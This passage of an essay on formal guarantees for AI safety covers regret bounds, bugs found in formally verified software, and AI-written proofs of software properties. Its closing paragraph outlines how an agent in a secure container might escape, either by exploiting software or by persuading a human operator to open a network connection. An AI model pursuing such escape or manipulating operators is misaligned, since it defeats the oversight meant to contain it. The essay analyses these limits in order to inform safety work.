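Suppose an AI system sends parcels by road or rail and earns a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time. One hypothesis is that a road parcel always has at least a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. Another is that a rail parcel has at least a 95 per cent chance. Neither hypothesis covers the other mode of transport. Without a model of traffic, weather or strikes, a system with low regret will earn about 0.9 or more per parcel in the long run if only the road hypothesis is true, and about 0.95 or more if both are true.

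The algorithms weigh the reward that an action might lose against the information it could provide about which hypotheses are true. They use a one-way distance to compare a belief with a hypothesis. For example, the road hypothesis allows any on-time rate of 90 per cent or more, so a belief that 92 per cent of road parcels arrive on time is at distance zero from it. A hypothesis therefore doesn't count as inaccurate just because it is vague, which partly solves the problem of measuring a model's distance from an open world.

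For tasks that consist of repeated episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows at most in proportion to

H√(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The average regret per episode therefore approaches zero, but slowly. To halve the bound, the system needs four times as many episodes. To keep it the same when the number of states doubles, it needs eight times as many. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, and nobody has yet shown whether a fast one can match the bound.

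At least one useful hypothesis on the list must still be true. This is a weaker requirement than an exact theory of the world, because a vague hypothesis is more likely to be true. But a hypothesis so vague that it can't be false may have a guaranteed value of zero.

A bigger problem for safety is that low regret doesn't rule out disasters. A system whose regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions could lose the full reward from about 1,000 of its first million decisions. A hypothesis also counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. If one bad decision could end all deliveries, the road hypothesis would be false, because no parcel would arrive on time afterwards, and so would any other hypothesis that promises a positive reward. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a disaster that can't be undone, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers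 most. It does cover a crash that ends an episode, as long as the next episode starts afresh.

### What goes wrong in verified software

Software provides the best evidence of how proofs fail in practice, because programmers have been proving properties of real programs for years. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system had a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and files, and compared the systems with one another.

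They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' environment. One server was written on the assumption that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another system depended on a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old message that arrived a second time could overwrite newer data. A flaw in a third system's tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

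These were research prototypes, and three systems are too few for a reliable failure rate. But the result supports both sides of the argument about AI. The proofs worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs were in parts that had been assumed to be correct. Those parts were small, typically a few hundred lines of code, so Fonseca and colleagues could build tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A safety case for an AI system would have to assume that a whole world model is correct, which is much harder to test.

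Later experience has been similar. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, a company that builds verified cryptography, reports that over a decade, bugs kept appearing in unverified interface code while large verified components had none. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified data-compression program with unusual inputs revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write the program and prove it correct.

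A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a dispute with Cryspen, describes an error in the company's formal specification of an encryption method. The specification computed a different function from the official standard. The developers had told the verifier to accept the relevant code without proof, so it never checked that code against the specification. According to Symbolic Software, the project's status page still listed the code as verified.

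In 2026, AI made it much easier to prove things about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 small test programs that call the libraries exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

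The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic is publishing components that the proofs assume are correct and has invited others to check the work.

Within these limits, the model can be very close to exact, because engineers design processors to follow a written set of instructions. Digital circuits also use a form of feedback, restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 as it passes through so that small electrical disturbances don't build up. Without this, the allowable error per step would be far smaller for a processor than for a system making a million decisions. At a billion steps per second, keeping the added risk below 1 per cent for a single day would require an error of at most about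 10⁻¹⁶ per step. Nobody designed human cells or societies to follow a specification, so modellers have to infer their rules from observation.

Other projects have extended the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about the complete behaviour of a Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal without changing its code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. If reviewers miss one error per 10,000 of those lines, two or three errors will remain.

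The critics predicted that AI would help with proofs but be of little use for models and specifications until it far surpassed human experts. That now looks too pessimistic for software, since one of Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents wrote specifications under human guidance. There is no comparable result yet for biology or human behaviour.

As proofs become easier to produce, it also becomes harder to keep up with checking their assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people used to trust verified programs partly because experts had spent years reviewing them and building on them. He roughly guesses that AI may have increased the amount of verified software a thousandfold, and it can't all get the same scrutiny. He recommends dropping the phrase "verified software" and stating which properties have been proved and what the proof assumes.

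For an AI agent in a secure container, such a statement might be that no program the agent runs can open a network connection if the processor and operating system behave as modelled. This would hold however cleverly the agent searched the software for a way out. It would not cover the agent persuading a human operator to open a connection.
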